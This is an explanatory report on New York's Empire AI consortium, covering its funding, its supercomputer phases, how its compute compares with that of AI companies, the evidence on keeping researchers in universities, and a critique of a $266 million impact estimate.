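# Empire AI's case for closing the compute gap between universities and AI companies

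## What is Empire AI, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Empire AI is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions in New York State that share a supercomputer, housed at the University at Buffalo, for artificial intelligence research. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2024, the state legislature approved money for it that April, and the first machine started running in October. New York State pays most of the cost, and the member institutions and a few philanthropists pay the rest. The founders argue that large technology companies hold the computing power that modern AI runs on, that universities cannot afford enough of their own, and that a shared machine would let academics do AI research in the public interest.

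### What compute is

"Compute" is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can handle thousands of calculations at once. One GPU is of little use for a large model, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them into a cluster. They measure its use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Empire AI's first cluster, Alpha, opened with 96 GPUs, according to a one-page summary by Empire AI (2025). Those GPUs provide 2,304 GPU-hours a day for everyone at the member institutions to share.

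An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, the cluster processes a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model predicts the data well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. A language model like OpenAI's GPT-4 trains for months on thousands of GPUs, according to *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), which the consultancy HR&Advisors prepared for a group named Friends of Empire AI. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but answering a million test questions takes a noticeable amount.

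Training is the expensive part of building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and companies now build almost all of them. But some developers publish the weights, or internal numbers, of their models. Anyone with enough compute can then run, inspect and alter these open-weight models without paying to train them.

HR&A Advisors also distinguish between a computer's capability, meaning the kinds of analysis it can do, and its capacity, meaning how much analysis it can do. A shared cluster has to trade one off against the other. At any given time, the same 96 GPUs can either run one job that wasn't possible before or finish a queue of ordinary jobs sooner.

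### The consortium, its money and its machines

The idea came from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, as the venture capitalist Fred Wilson recounts in a blog post, AVC's *Empire AI*. Wilson was an early supporter of the project, and his account reflects that. The two met in the summer of 2023 to talk about philanthropy, and Secunda said that academic institutions lacked the AI infrastructure of the top technology companies and that he wanted to fix that. He already planned for New York's universities, the state government and donors to pay jointly for one large facility upstate. Secunda then persuaded Hochul, the universities and Jim Simons, the philanthropist whose foundation later supplied the first machine. Hochul announced the consortium on January 8, 2024, according to a client note from the law firm Akin, *New York Announces Creation of Consortium Named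 'Empire AI'* (2024), and included it in her State of the State address that week.

Empire AI had seven founding members: the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY), Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute (the Simons Foundation's in-house research arm). Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester have since joined, with help from state funding that Governor Hochul secured in May 2025, according to her office's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

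Under the founding statute, the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), the state owns the permanent facility and the consortium, a not-for-profit corporation, operates it. The statute also sets the purpose, which is to advance "ethical and public interest uses" of AI. Empire AI announced in 2025 that its board has 16 members, 14 of them voting, and that Secunda chairs it.

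The original budget was a little over $400 million, which Wilson notes was to build and operate the facility over ten years, or roughly $40 million a year. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) lists a $250 million capital grant from the state, $25 million over ten years through SUNY, and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private donors, so about two thirds of the planned money was public. Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer were to contribute $25 million each, according to Fox-Sowell's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*.

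Empire AI's total funding passed $500 million in 2025. Most of the increase came from that year's state budget, which added $90 million and raised the state's capital commitment to as much as $340 million, the Central New York Business Journal reported. HR&A Advisors put construction and equipment costs for all three phases at much less than the total, $196 million between 2024 and 2027.

Those phases are Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Alpha started in October 2024 on hardware from the Simons Foundation. Most accounts call the hardware a gift, but the law firm Loeb (2024), which drafted the agreements, describes it as an equipment loan. Beta, a $40 million NVIDIA system with 11 times Alpha's training capacity, came fully online in August 2026. Gamma is to be the permanent, full-scale facility.

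Gamma is late. In February 2025, Empire AI's one-page summary still gave 2026 as the completion date for the full center, and later that year the consortium told the press it was on track for the end of 2026. By August 2026, Hochul's office was giving the end of 2027. According to Columbia University's *Empire AI* page, the building will open in mid-to-late 2027 and the full system will run from the first half of 2028. The newest date, late summer 2028, comes from the groundbreaking on November 19, 2026, according to UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026).

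Some of this disagreement is about whether "finished" means the building or a working computer inside it, which will come later. The $74.5 million building should be substantially complete in late 2027, according to Buffalo Rising's *Gilbane Invites Local Contractors to Empire AI Opportunities & Awareness Session* (2026). Even the building is about a year behind the 2025 schedule, and researchers will get the machine about 20 months after the end of 2026.

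### The four claims

The founders' argument runs as a chain:

1. Companies hold the compute, and universities cannot afford it.
2. By pooling their money, institutions can buy a machine that none of them could build alone.
3. Access to that machine produces research in the public interest, and it attracts and keeps talented people.
4. Access also lets academics study the problems that AI itself presents.

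When Alpha launched, Hochul's office wrote that computing resources are "prohibitively expensive and difficult to obtain" and increasingly held by large technology companies, leaving researchers, public interest organizations and small firms behind. The consortium says more bluntly in *Who We Are* that big tech companies "are cornering the market." Jeremy Blackburn, a SUNY researcher whose lab studies how AI could help put hate-speech policies into practice, defended the project from a user's perspective in Empire Report's *Empire AI is Essential Lifeline for Academic Research*. The complaints concern both the price of computing and the power of the companies that control it. Public money can address the price, but it is much less clear how a university cluster would affect the companies' power, since they keep all their GPUs.

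Secunda called Empire AI "a scientific asset no institution could create on its own." The consortium says more carefully that individual universities could not "readily" build at this scale. That qualification seems right, because HR&A Advisors' list of comparable machines includes HiPerGator, which the University of Florida alone runs for its own researchers. SUNY's chancellor, John King, argued in Newsday in 2024 that the universities could acquire the necessary computing resources by coming together, and HR&A Advisors compare the result to a public library, where people borrow what it would be wasteful for each of them to buy. But two thirds of the original budget comes from the state, so the subsidy probably does more than the sharing to make the machine affordable.

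The claim about research and talent has the most advocates. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, said at Alpha's launch that this kind of research would find new ways for AI to help with problems such as health care and climate adaptation. In Route Fifty's *Empire AI is already making rapid progress in drug discovery* (2026), Venu Govindaraju, who oversees research at the University at Buffalo, described a drug discovery project in which each round of protein design took six days with Alpha, down from six months or more. He also said that some faculty now choose Buffalo over higher-ranked universities because of Empire AI. Robert Harrison, the consortium's interim executive director at the time of HR&A Advisors' study, also spoke of a return "in faculty recruitment." Both recruitment claims are impressions from administrators with a stake in the project, and neither administrator gave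 figures to support them.

"Talent" is also ambiguous. Gaining it can mean bringing a professor from another state to Buffalo, or keeping one at a university who might otherwise accept a company's offer. The founders mostly talk about the gain to New York. Secunda gave Cornell $10.5 million for 25 two-year postdoctoral posts tied to Empire AI, and said in Empire AI's *No better way to turbo-charge a research program* that their holders would afterwards "go to work in the industry or other academic institutions." He counted both as success. Donors have since gone further in paying for people as well as machines. The Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) announced a $70 million effort to create more than 120 early-career posts across the state.

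Empire AI's mission statement includes the "challenges presented by AI itself," a goal that predates the recent attention to it. In 2024, Morrisett gave it as the second of his two reasons why universities need modern machines, saying that academics would explore the limits of AI and the policies needed for the public to trust it. The phrase is very broad, covering both bias in a hospital's diagnostic model and the loss of human control over a frontier model, which call for quite different equipment and access. A team designing proteins needs a computer much faster than its old one, and the number of GPUs OpenAI has makes little difference to that team. Someone who wants to examine OpenAI's newest system is in a harder position, because the company owns the model.

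### How much the founders promise

Empire AI describes Beta as providing computing power "typically available only to the largest technology companies," and Harrison used nearly the same words about the whole project in 2024. This is a weaker claim than parity with those companies, because a machine of a size that usually only they buy can still be a small fraction of what any one of them runs. When Hochul describes Beta as the country's most powerful academic research computer, she is likewise comparing it only with other universities' machines.

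A stronger idea is that universities could build frontier models themselves. Wilson comes closest to saying this. He wrote that academic institutions need to be "on equal footing" with large technology companies, and that Empire AI's model could help make that possible, particularly if more states copied it. HR&A Advisors wrote that the completed system would rival the top private and public facilities in the world, although they expected Gamma to place only in the top 20 supercomputers of late 2025. Wilson was writing about access to infrastructure and HR&A Advisors about the rank of a facility, and neither said that a university would train a frontier model on it. If Empire AI turns out to be far too small for that, Wilson's hope of equal footing would be less realistic, but the consortium could still keep its stated promise.

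### From economic leadership to AI safety

In 2024 the public case was mostly about New York's economy. Tech:NYC, a trade group, issued a *Memo of Support* for the budget proposal that quoted Hochul's ambition to make the state "the global leader in AI research and development" and listed benefits such as a larger tech workforce, AI-powered businesses and a stronger appeal to chip manufacturers. King urged legislators to act before another state did. When the budget deal came in April, Hochul said that whoever led in AI would "dominate the next chapter of human history," as the Central New York Business Journal reported. Later that month she called it "our Erie Canal moment" and said she hoped New York would become the next Silicon Valley, according to WSKG's *Artificial intelligence initiative could be New York state's next Erie Canal* (2024). Hochul's office wrote in October 2024 that the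 concentration of compute had "enormous implications for AI safety," but this was one clause in a long press release in which most of the officials talked about discovery and leadership.

In January 2026, Hochul announced a center at Binghamton University for research on what SUNY called the "safety, security, and transparency" of AI systems, with $30 million from donors led by Secunda and $25 million from SUNY. Kiran Keshav, Empire AI's research computing director, described the combination of Empire AI and the center as shared computing power "paired with independent research" (Keshav, 2026, in *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026*). The center launched in November as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), less than two months before developers of frontier models take on new duties under the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety and transparency law. Hochul argued that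 too much was at stake to "simply take AI companies at their word," as quoted in *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

That is slightly at odds with the 2024 argument. Officials who want the next Silicon Valley hope AI companies will come to New York and grow there, while an independent testing center makes sense only if those companies' own assurances are not enough. Hochul has continued to make both arguments. Nine days after the NYCAIRR announcement, at the groundbreaking for Gamma, she recalled a commitment to put New York "at the forefront of the AI revolution" and, in the same sentence, called safe and responsible development a top priority.

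## How large is the gap, and how much of it does Empire AI close?

The founders are right that companies hold most of the compute, and the gap has widened since they first said so in 2024. Alpha and Beta together have less than a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so Empire AI closes almost none of the gap. It makes a much bigger difference to a researcher whose lab has a handful of GPUs.

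### How universities fell behind

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) used a database of about 650 notable machine learning models to examine who built the quarter of each period's models that used the most compute. Academic labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only industry authors built around 81%. Counting models as notable because they were widely used could have inflated companies' share, so the researchers excluded models that qualified only on that basis.

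They also compared the hardware reported in papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the main venues for AI research. Groups with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as other groups did, and around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. They then searched about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields for words like "GPU" and "large-scale." Subfields whose abstracts used such words more often had a smaller share of papers from purely academic teams.

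These are correlations, and compute isn't the only possible cause. Besiroglu and colleagues emphasize lack of money, but they also note that universities rarely employ engineers who can run large clusters, and that many academics prefer questions that don't need much compute. A shared machine can help with the lack of money and, if it comes with staff, the lack of engineers.

The study also predicted that outside scrutiny of AI would weaken, because companies publish less of what they build and outsiders can't test models they can't access. Among 94 papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an all-industry team was about 32 percentage points less likely to release its code than an all-academic one. Academics also lose less by publishing a model's flaws, because they have no product to protect. But the study didn't measure how much scrutiny models actually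 received, and its data include a partial counterexample. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, so academics can do plenty of work on a company's model if the company publishes it.

### The gap in 2026

Those data end in 2022. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and academics working without a company built one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This count covers all notable models, not just compute-intensive ones, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier 10%. The developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release their training code, which fits the prediction about openness.

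The research institute Epoch AI measures companies' compute in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips (the main type in Alpha) that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI had quadrupled its compute in each of the previous two years. Anthropic had about 1.2 million. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

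Empire AI charges twice as many service units for an hour on a Beta GPU as for an hour on an Alpha GPU. If that roughly reflects the difference in computing power, Alpha and Beta together come to about 770 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI had about 2,300 times as many. At that ratio, OpenAI's chips could do a year of Empire AI's work in about four hours. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving its roughly one billion users, so a fairer comparison counts only the half that went to research and training, which is still more than 1,000 times Empire AI's total.

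The difference in spending is just as large. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it spends $40 million, the price of Beta, about every nine hours.

Beta looks much bigger when compared with what a university has. Stanford had about 300 GPUs in late 2024, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They're Fighting To Change That*. Beta has nearly that many, and they are a newer and faster type.

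### What a researcher gets

Alpha has had 192 GPUs since its upgrade in fall 2025, twice its original number, according to Columbia University. Beta has 288 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, in four racks of 72, and 60 nodes without GPUs for ordinary data processing. Together, the two clusters supply 6.3 million service units a year, about 90% of what they would deliver running nonstop. Each institutional allocation is 700,000 units, so the total covers nine allocations. The consortium has ten members, but Columbia's page still lists nine.

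An approved project at Columbia can initially request up to 2,000 units and ask for more later. On Beta, 2,000 units buy 1,000 GPU-hours. Each job on Beta must request at least four GPUs, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information*, and four GPUs running continuously would use 1,000 GPU-hours in a little over ten days. HR&A Advisors describe access to Empire AI as free, but at Columbia a unit costs 50 cents, of which the university pays half, so those ten days cost the researcher $500. Projects that run out of units can still use a free, low-priority queue, where other people's jobs may interrupt theirs.

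An institution's full 700,000 units equal about 40 Beta GPUs running all year, for all of its researchers together.

The increase from Beta is harder to determine. Hochul's office gives an 11-fold increase in training capacity over Alpha, while *Empire AI Beta*, a page for researchers at the University at Albany, gives "up to 7x." Beta supplies six times as many service units as Alpha did when it opened and three times as many as the upgraded Alpha. Prices don't have to match performance exactly, but researchers pay in service units, so the smaller multiples are closer to the increase they can buy.

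### What Beta could train

A standard estimate of the FLOP needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). For a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

Beta's output depends on how fast its GPUs run in practice, and 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each one is a reasonable assumption. The closest published check is Horizon, a new supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center that uses the same generation of NVIDIA chip. TACC, as the center is known, lists 20 exaflops for 4,000 GPUs at the precision commonly used in training, or a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ per second each. Peak figures like this often count a shortcut that doubles the number and that most training runs can't use. If this one does, 10¹⁵ is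 40% of the real ceiling, which is about what a well-run job achieves. Over a year, then:

288 GPUs × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table shows how long several training runs would take if Beta did nothing else.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on all of Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² | 3 to 4 days |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ | about 13 days |
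| Sparse model with 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁴ | about 4 months |
| The RAISE Act's compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| Dense model with 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 13 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 55 years |

Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. Newer runs are probably larger, since the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the leading companies no longer publish the details. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed speed either. Even if every GPU ran continuously at Horizon's listed peak, Beta would need more than two years to reach the RAISE Act's threshold.

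The top of the table is more encouraging. In 2024 Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told TheWrap, "All U.S. universities combined could not build a version of ChatGPT right now." OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT from GPT-3's successors. Even if that took ten times GPT-3's compute, Beta could supply that much in a little over four months. So a few New York universities now have enough compute to build something like the ChatGPT of 2022, though they would also need the data and the engineers.

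The University at Albany's page describes Beta's GPUs as "capable of training trillion-parameter models," and they do have enough memory for that. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and the running averages used to calculate the next correction. A trillion parameters therefore need about 16 terabytes, and Beta's GPUs have about 50 terabytes in total.

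The main constraint is training time, which depends heavily on the type of model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A common rule of thumb is to train it on about 20 tokens per parameter, which would take Beta 13 years for a model with a trillion parameters. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the one in the table uses 32 billion out of a trillion. Training it would take a feasible four months, but nobody else could use Beta during that time, and the run would use 1.6 million service units, more than two institutions together get in a year. Beta is much better suited to adapting or studying an existing open-weight model of that size, which needs the memory but far less computing time.

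Gamma won't do much to close the gap. HR&A Advisors expected it to be at least five times as powerful as Alpha and Beta. But if the compute used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, it will have grown more than 15-fold by late summer 2028, when Gamma is due to start operating.

### Is Beta the most powerful academic computer in the country?

Hochul's office said so on August 5, 2026, when Beta came fully online. But a month earlier, the Texas center had announced in *Opening The Future of Science* (TACC, 2026) that Horizon's 4,000 GPUs were operational, about 14 times as many as Beta has. The August statement could be defended because scientists couldn't use Horizon until it opened to early users on November 17 (Yarbrough, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, 2026). Two days later, at the Gamma groundbreaking, Hochul said that Empire AI was already giving researchers "the most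 powerful academic AI computing resources in the country," as UBNow reported. By then the claim was wrong, at least on the number and type of GPUs.

Texas A&M's VISION machine is a third contender. Texas A&M (2026) announced in June that VISION ranked 66th on the TOP500, the best-known list of the world's fastest supercomputers, higher than any other American academic computer. HR&A Advisors had estimated that Beta would have made the top 50 in late 2025. The TOP500 ranks machines on a test of high-precision arithmetic, though, so a machine's rank is a poor guide to how well it trains AI models.

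Columbia presents the title as the goal for Gamma, which seems more accurate but may still be optimistic. HR&A Advisors' minimum for Gamma, five times Alpha and Beta, is equivalent to about 1,900 Beta GPUs. That is just under half of Horizon, so Gamma would have to be more than twice the minimum to overtake it.

Who can get time on each machine probably matters more to a researcher in New York. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for Horizon, which serves scientists across the country. It also supported Nexus, an AI supercomputer that Georgia Tech built with the University of Illinois and opened to researchers nationwide in October (Georgia Tech, 2026). The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that gives researchers access to computers, data and models, began as a pilot led by the NSF with contributions from government agencies and companies. In late 2024 Wald and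 Stanford colleagues were lobbying Congress for a bill to make NAIRR permanent, and the sum under discussion was $400 to $500 million a year for six years. Empire AI's entire funding would cover about one of those years.

Researchers in New York can apply for time on national machines too, but they compete with researchers across the country for it. Empire AI reserves its computing time for ten institutions and doesn't give accounts to outside collaborators, so its members may get more from it than its size suggests.

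More states may soon have something similar. The NSF has announced a program of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs to pay for shared regional computing. Hochul's office says Empire AI was the model for the program, although it has an interest in saying so.

Britain's national machine at the University of Bristol, Isambard-AI, is about seven times as large as Alpha and Beta combined. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes a design with 5,448 GPUs, each built around an H100. It puts the cost at more than £200 million for the hardware and its housing, and more than £300 million including five to six years of operation. That is much more than New York has spent on its first two clusters, but less than Empire AI's total funding. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 320 H100-equivalents for every GPU in Isambard-AI.

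### How much compute do academics need?

Most academics aren't trying to train a frontier model. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on an NSF workshop where AI researchers and computing specialists described many academic projects that each need a small or medium amount of compute, and a smaller number that need a great deal. They estimated that everyone would need four to eight GPUs and many would need 100 or more.

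Empire AI suits smaller projects. Columbia's starting allocation is enough to run eight Beta GPUs for about five days, which allows a decent set of experiments. The same allocation would cover 100 GPUs for only ten hours. A project that needed 100 GPUs all year would use a third of Beta, more than the allocations of two institutions combined.

Academics still need more compute. Gil and Jha also reported that researchers choose topics to fit the machines they have, so a shortage of compute hides some of the demand for it. They wrote that work needing only paid access to a company's model dominates the academic literature, while more basic questions go unstudied. One such question is which parts of the training data give a model a particular ability. Answering it can mean training many models on different data and comparing them. Beta could train about 100 of the 7-billion-parameter models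 in a year if it did nothing else, or far more models of smaller sizes. Research like this suits a shared university machine because it is too big for one lab's GPUs and of little commercial interest.

Visible demand for Empire AI already exceeds the supply. When Beta came fully online, more than 300 projects were waiting to use it, according to Hochul's office, while Alpha had supported about 130 in nearly two years. The University at Buffalo told its unsuccessful applicants for 2025–26 that there were "many more proposals than the system can support." It advised them to prepare for the next round on the university's own cluster, where waits can be long even for a single GPU.

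A queue of projects is a rough measure of need, because cheap computing attracts applications and some of the 300 projects may need very little. If all 6.3 million service units were split equally, each project would get 21,000 a year, or slightly more than one Beta GPU running continuously. Empire AI began enforcing its allocations only on October 1, 2026, so it is too early to tell how much of this demand will last.

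## Does shared compute keep researchers in universities and serve the public interest?

Empire AI makes some academic research much faster, and its users describe this convincingly. The evidence that it keeps researchers in universities is weaker. Its supporters estimate that it could be worth $266 million a year, but this assumes it could achieve far more than is plausible for a shared computer.

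### The evidence on recruitment

HR&A Advisors wrote that research institutions "consistently find" that supercomputers help them recruit and retain talented people, but they support this with four quotations and give no figures for hires or departures. In one quotation, Robert Harrison talks about faculty recruitment at Empire AI. In another, the Columbia statistician Tian Zheng says that Empire AI would help universities train people to work in New York's tech industry rather than stay in academia. The other two come from officials at the University of Florida and Stanford praising their own machines, and the Stanford official was making a prediction.

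The University of Florida's experience suggests that such figures would be hard to interpret anyway. The university has committed to hiring 100 new faculty members in AI and related fields, so people may have come for the jobs rather than the computer. Figures for Empire AI would be hard to interpret for the same reason, because donors are paying for more than 120 early-career posts in New York.

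The lack of figures doesn't show that the founders are wrong, because even a real effect could be too small to see. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. By the early 2020s, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year, up from 2.2%. At that rate, about 17 of Empire AI's roughly 500 users would leave in a year. If access to the machine led a quarter of them to stay, the universities would keep about four people, a difference that could easily be chance.

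### Why academics leave

Pay is the most obvious reason researchers leave universities. In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million, against $392,000 for the top 1% in academia, both in 2015 dollars, according to Akcigit and colleagues. That gap was about $300,000 in 2001. The pay gap is much smaller for most people. Researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities.

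The most extreme offers are more recent. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recounts that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, about half of what Empire AI has raised in total.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share at six large technology firms doubled to 11%. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to leave academia, and that their later work tended to be less novel.

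It is harder to tell how much compute matters to these decisions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Just over 500 people answered, from a pool of about 31,000. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues' *Resource Democratization* (2024) reports that 90% of respondents rated talent or specialized knowledge as very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly. If their budget doubled, the first thing about half would do is hire people, while about a fifth would buy compute. CSET's *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports that most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

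Heavy users of compute were the exception. They worried more about getting enough of it and were more likely to consider it an important factor in leaving academia. Empire AI is most useful to these researchers. There are probably more of them now that large language models have become central to the field, so the survey may understate how much compute matters today.

Freedom to publish helps universities compete for researchers. Sanders and Schneier cite studies finding that people accept about 20% less pay for industry research jobs that allow publication than for those that forbid it. Technology companies used to let the academics they hired keep publishing, but the companies have published less as the AI race has intensified, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025).

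That gives universities something to offer, but only if they have enough compute for the research. Kilian Weinberger, a Cornell computer scientist who trains language models on Alpha, told HR&A Advisors that his team's only alternative to Empire AI was the private sector, where the team couldn't have published its results. This is the most convincing version of the talent claim, but Weinberger was describing where one project would have run and didn't mention leaving Cornell.

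### Competing on something other than pay

Sanders and Schneier argue that universities shouldn't try to match industry salaries. They think science depends much more on teams than on stars, so a university will get less for its money if it spends it on a few famous people. They would raise pay for graduate students and postdocs, limit raises for prominent professors, and reward academics who advise governments or maintain free software. They also want universities to defend researchers' intellectual freedom and stay committed to the public interest.

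Their main example is Apertus, an open language model built by two Swiss universities with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They say little about using compute to keep researchers in universities, but Apertus needed a public supercomputer. Empire AI's shared machine and its donors' early-career posts fit their advice quite well.

The argument about teams is a less persuasive reason not to worry about departures. A team can suffer when its leader leaves, even though papers by larger teams have more impact on average. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes a study of 221 North American professors who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. When the number of tenured professors leaving a university was one standard deviation above average, about 13% fewer of its later graduates became AI entrepreneurs. That should concern New York, which wants Empire AI to produce new companies.

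Empire AI also risks helping companies recruit. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. If Alpha and Beta help young researchers get papers into these conferences, those researchers will also come to recruiters' attention. Among students, however, acceptance moved men toward the large firms and women toward tenure-track jobs.

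Researchers who joined those firms published about 57% less after five years than those who took tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses roughly 1,000 AI papers a year this way, though they treat the number with caution. When a postdoc leaves Buffalo for a company in Manhattan, the state's economy still gains, and Tom Secunda would count the move as a success, but it is a loss if the aim is to keep research public.

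### Who chooses the projects

Governor Hochul said at the groundbreaking in November that the state's AI initiative aims for good, not profit (BTPM, *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus*, 2026). In practice, the member institutions have to interpret that aim, because each one allocates its own share of computing time. Columbia accepts proposals from anyone whose full-time post allows them to lead research projects, and considers requests for extra time case by case. Its eligibility rule has no requirements about the subject of the research.

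Data rules probably limit what researchers can study on Empire AI more than any test of public interest does. The system isn't certified to hold sensitive data such as identifiable patient records. Columbia expects part of it to qualify by late 2026 or early 2027. Until then, medical researchers can use the system only with data that doesn't identify patients.

HR&A Advisors counted 139 projects on Alpha by November 2025:

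| Field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Technology and digital media | 52 |
| Biotech and life sciences | 47 |
| Advanced manufacturing and clean technology | 40 |

HR&A Advisors sorted its case studies into categories from the state's list of priority industries. It classified research on how brains make decisions as technology and digital media, and a project on local climate forecasts as manufacturing and clean technology. These categories show which businesses might benefit from the research, but little about how it might benefit the public.

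Columbia had 34 Empire AI projects and Cornell had 27, together 44% of the total. The two public university systems, SUNY and CUNY, had 33 between them, although the state pays most of Empire AI's costs. These counts don't show how much computing time each project used, and usage may be more evenly split because the institutions receive equal allocations.

### What faster computing changed

Jeremy Blackburn, who studies online antisemitism at Binghamton University, estimated in Empire Report that the lab's old hardware would have needed nearly 20 years to run experiments on just a sample of the billions of social media data points the lab collects each year. With Empire AI, Blackburn expected to finish in weeks, a speedup of at least a hundredfold. The lab can therefore do a study that it would otherwise never have started.

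Thomas Grant at the University at Buffalo is building a model that predicts how proteins change shape, using data from X-ray experiments. One round of training would have taken three months on the few GPUs Grant's team had, but takes one or two days on Alpha. Christine Constantinople's neuroscience lab at New York University reports that a task that took about a week on the university's own computers now takes a day.

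How much a lab gains depends heavily on what computing it had before. Constantinople's sevenfold speedup may be a better guide for researchers whose university already runs a decent cluster. The researchers estimated all three figures themselves, but the figures are believable because a large cluster should be about this much faster than a handful of GPUs.

None of this shows how much the public will benefit. HR&A Advisors often describe a project's potential by citing the full cost of the problem it might help address. For example, they connect Sozanne Solmaz's work on a protein mutation that harms infants' brains to the $18.9 billion New York spends each year on caring for people with dementia. The research could eventually help with dementia, but that figure doesn't measure how likely that is.

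### The $266 million estimate

HR&A Advisors calculate Empire AI's potential value to research in three steps:

1. The three groups of industries produce about $257.2 billion a year in New York.
2. HR&A Advisors assume that these industries spend between 4% and 12% of that on research and development, which comes to $22.1 billion.
3. They assume that Empire AI, together with wider use of AI tools, raises annual productivity growth from 0.9% to 2.1%. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, and 1.2% of $22.1 billion is $266 million.

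The result depends mainly on the third step, whose 2.1% figure comes from *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). In that paper, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson studied 151 models for two computer vision tasks and found that compute contributed more to progress on these tasks than equipment does in most research. They then used an economic model to estimate that productivity growth across the whole economy would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year if deep learning spread throughout American research and made all of it as dependent on computing as those two tasks. They didn't estimate the effect of a university supercomputer.

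HR&A Advisors apply the whole increase to all research spending in three industries, though most of that spending is by companies that can't use Empire AI. They say the estimate holds only if tools and models from Empire AI become standard in those industries. But companies are adopting AI anyway, mostly with tools from other companies, and the calculation doesn't subtract the increase that would have happened without Empire AI.

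HR&A Advisors estimated that AI's contribution to research in three of the state's main industries would be worth $2.7 billion over ten years, more than five times Empire AI's funding of about $500 million. Even if that estimate were right, Empire AI would have to cause nearly a fifth of the gain to break even, which seems very unlikely with a few thousand GPUs at most.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that shared facilities can increase researchers' output. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson cite a 2017 study of Britain's Diamond Light Source, a shared machine that produces intense X-rays for many kinds of research. After it opened, scientists nearby published more relative to scientists elsewhere in the country. Empire AI could plausibly do the same for its members. Comparing their output with that of similar universities would be a much more useful test than the $266 million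 figure.

### The data-center exemption

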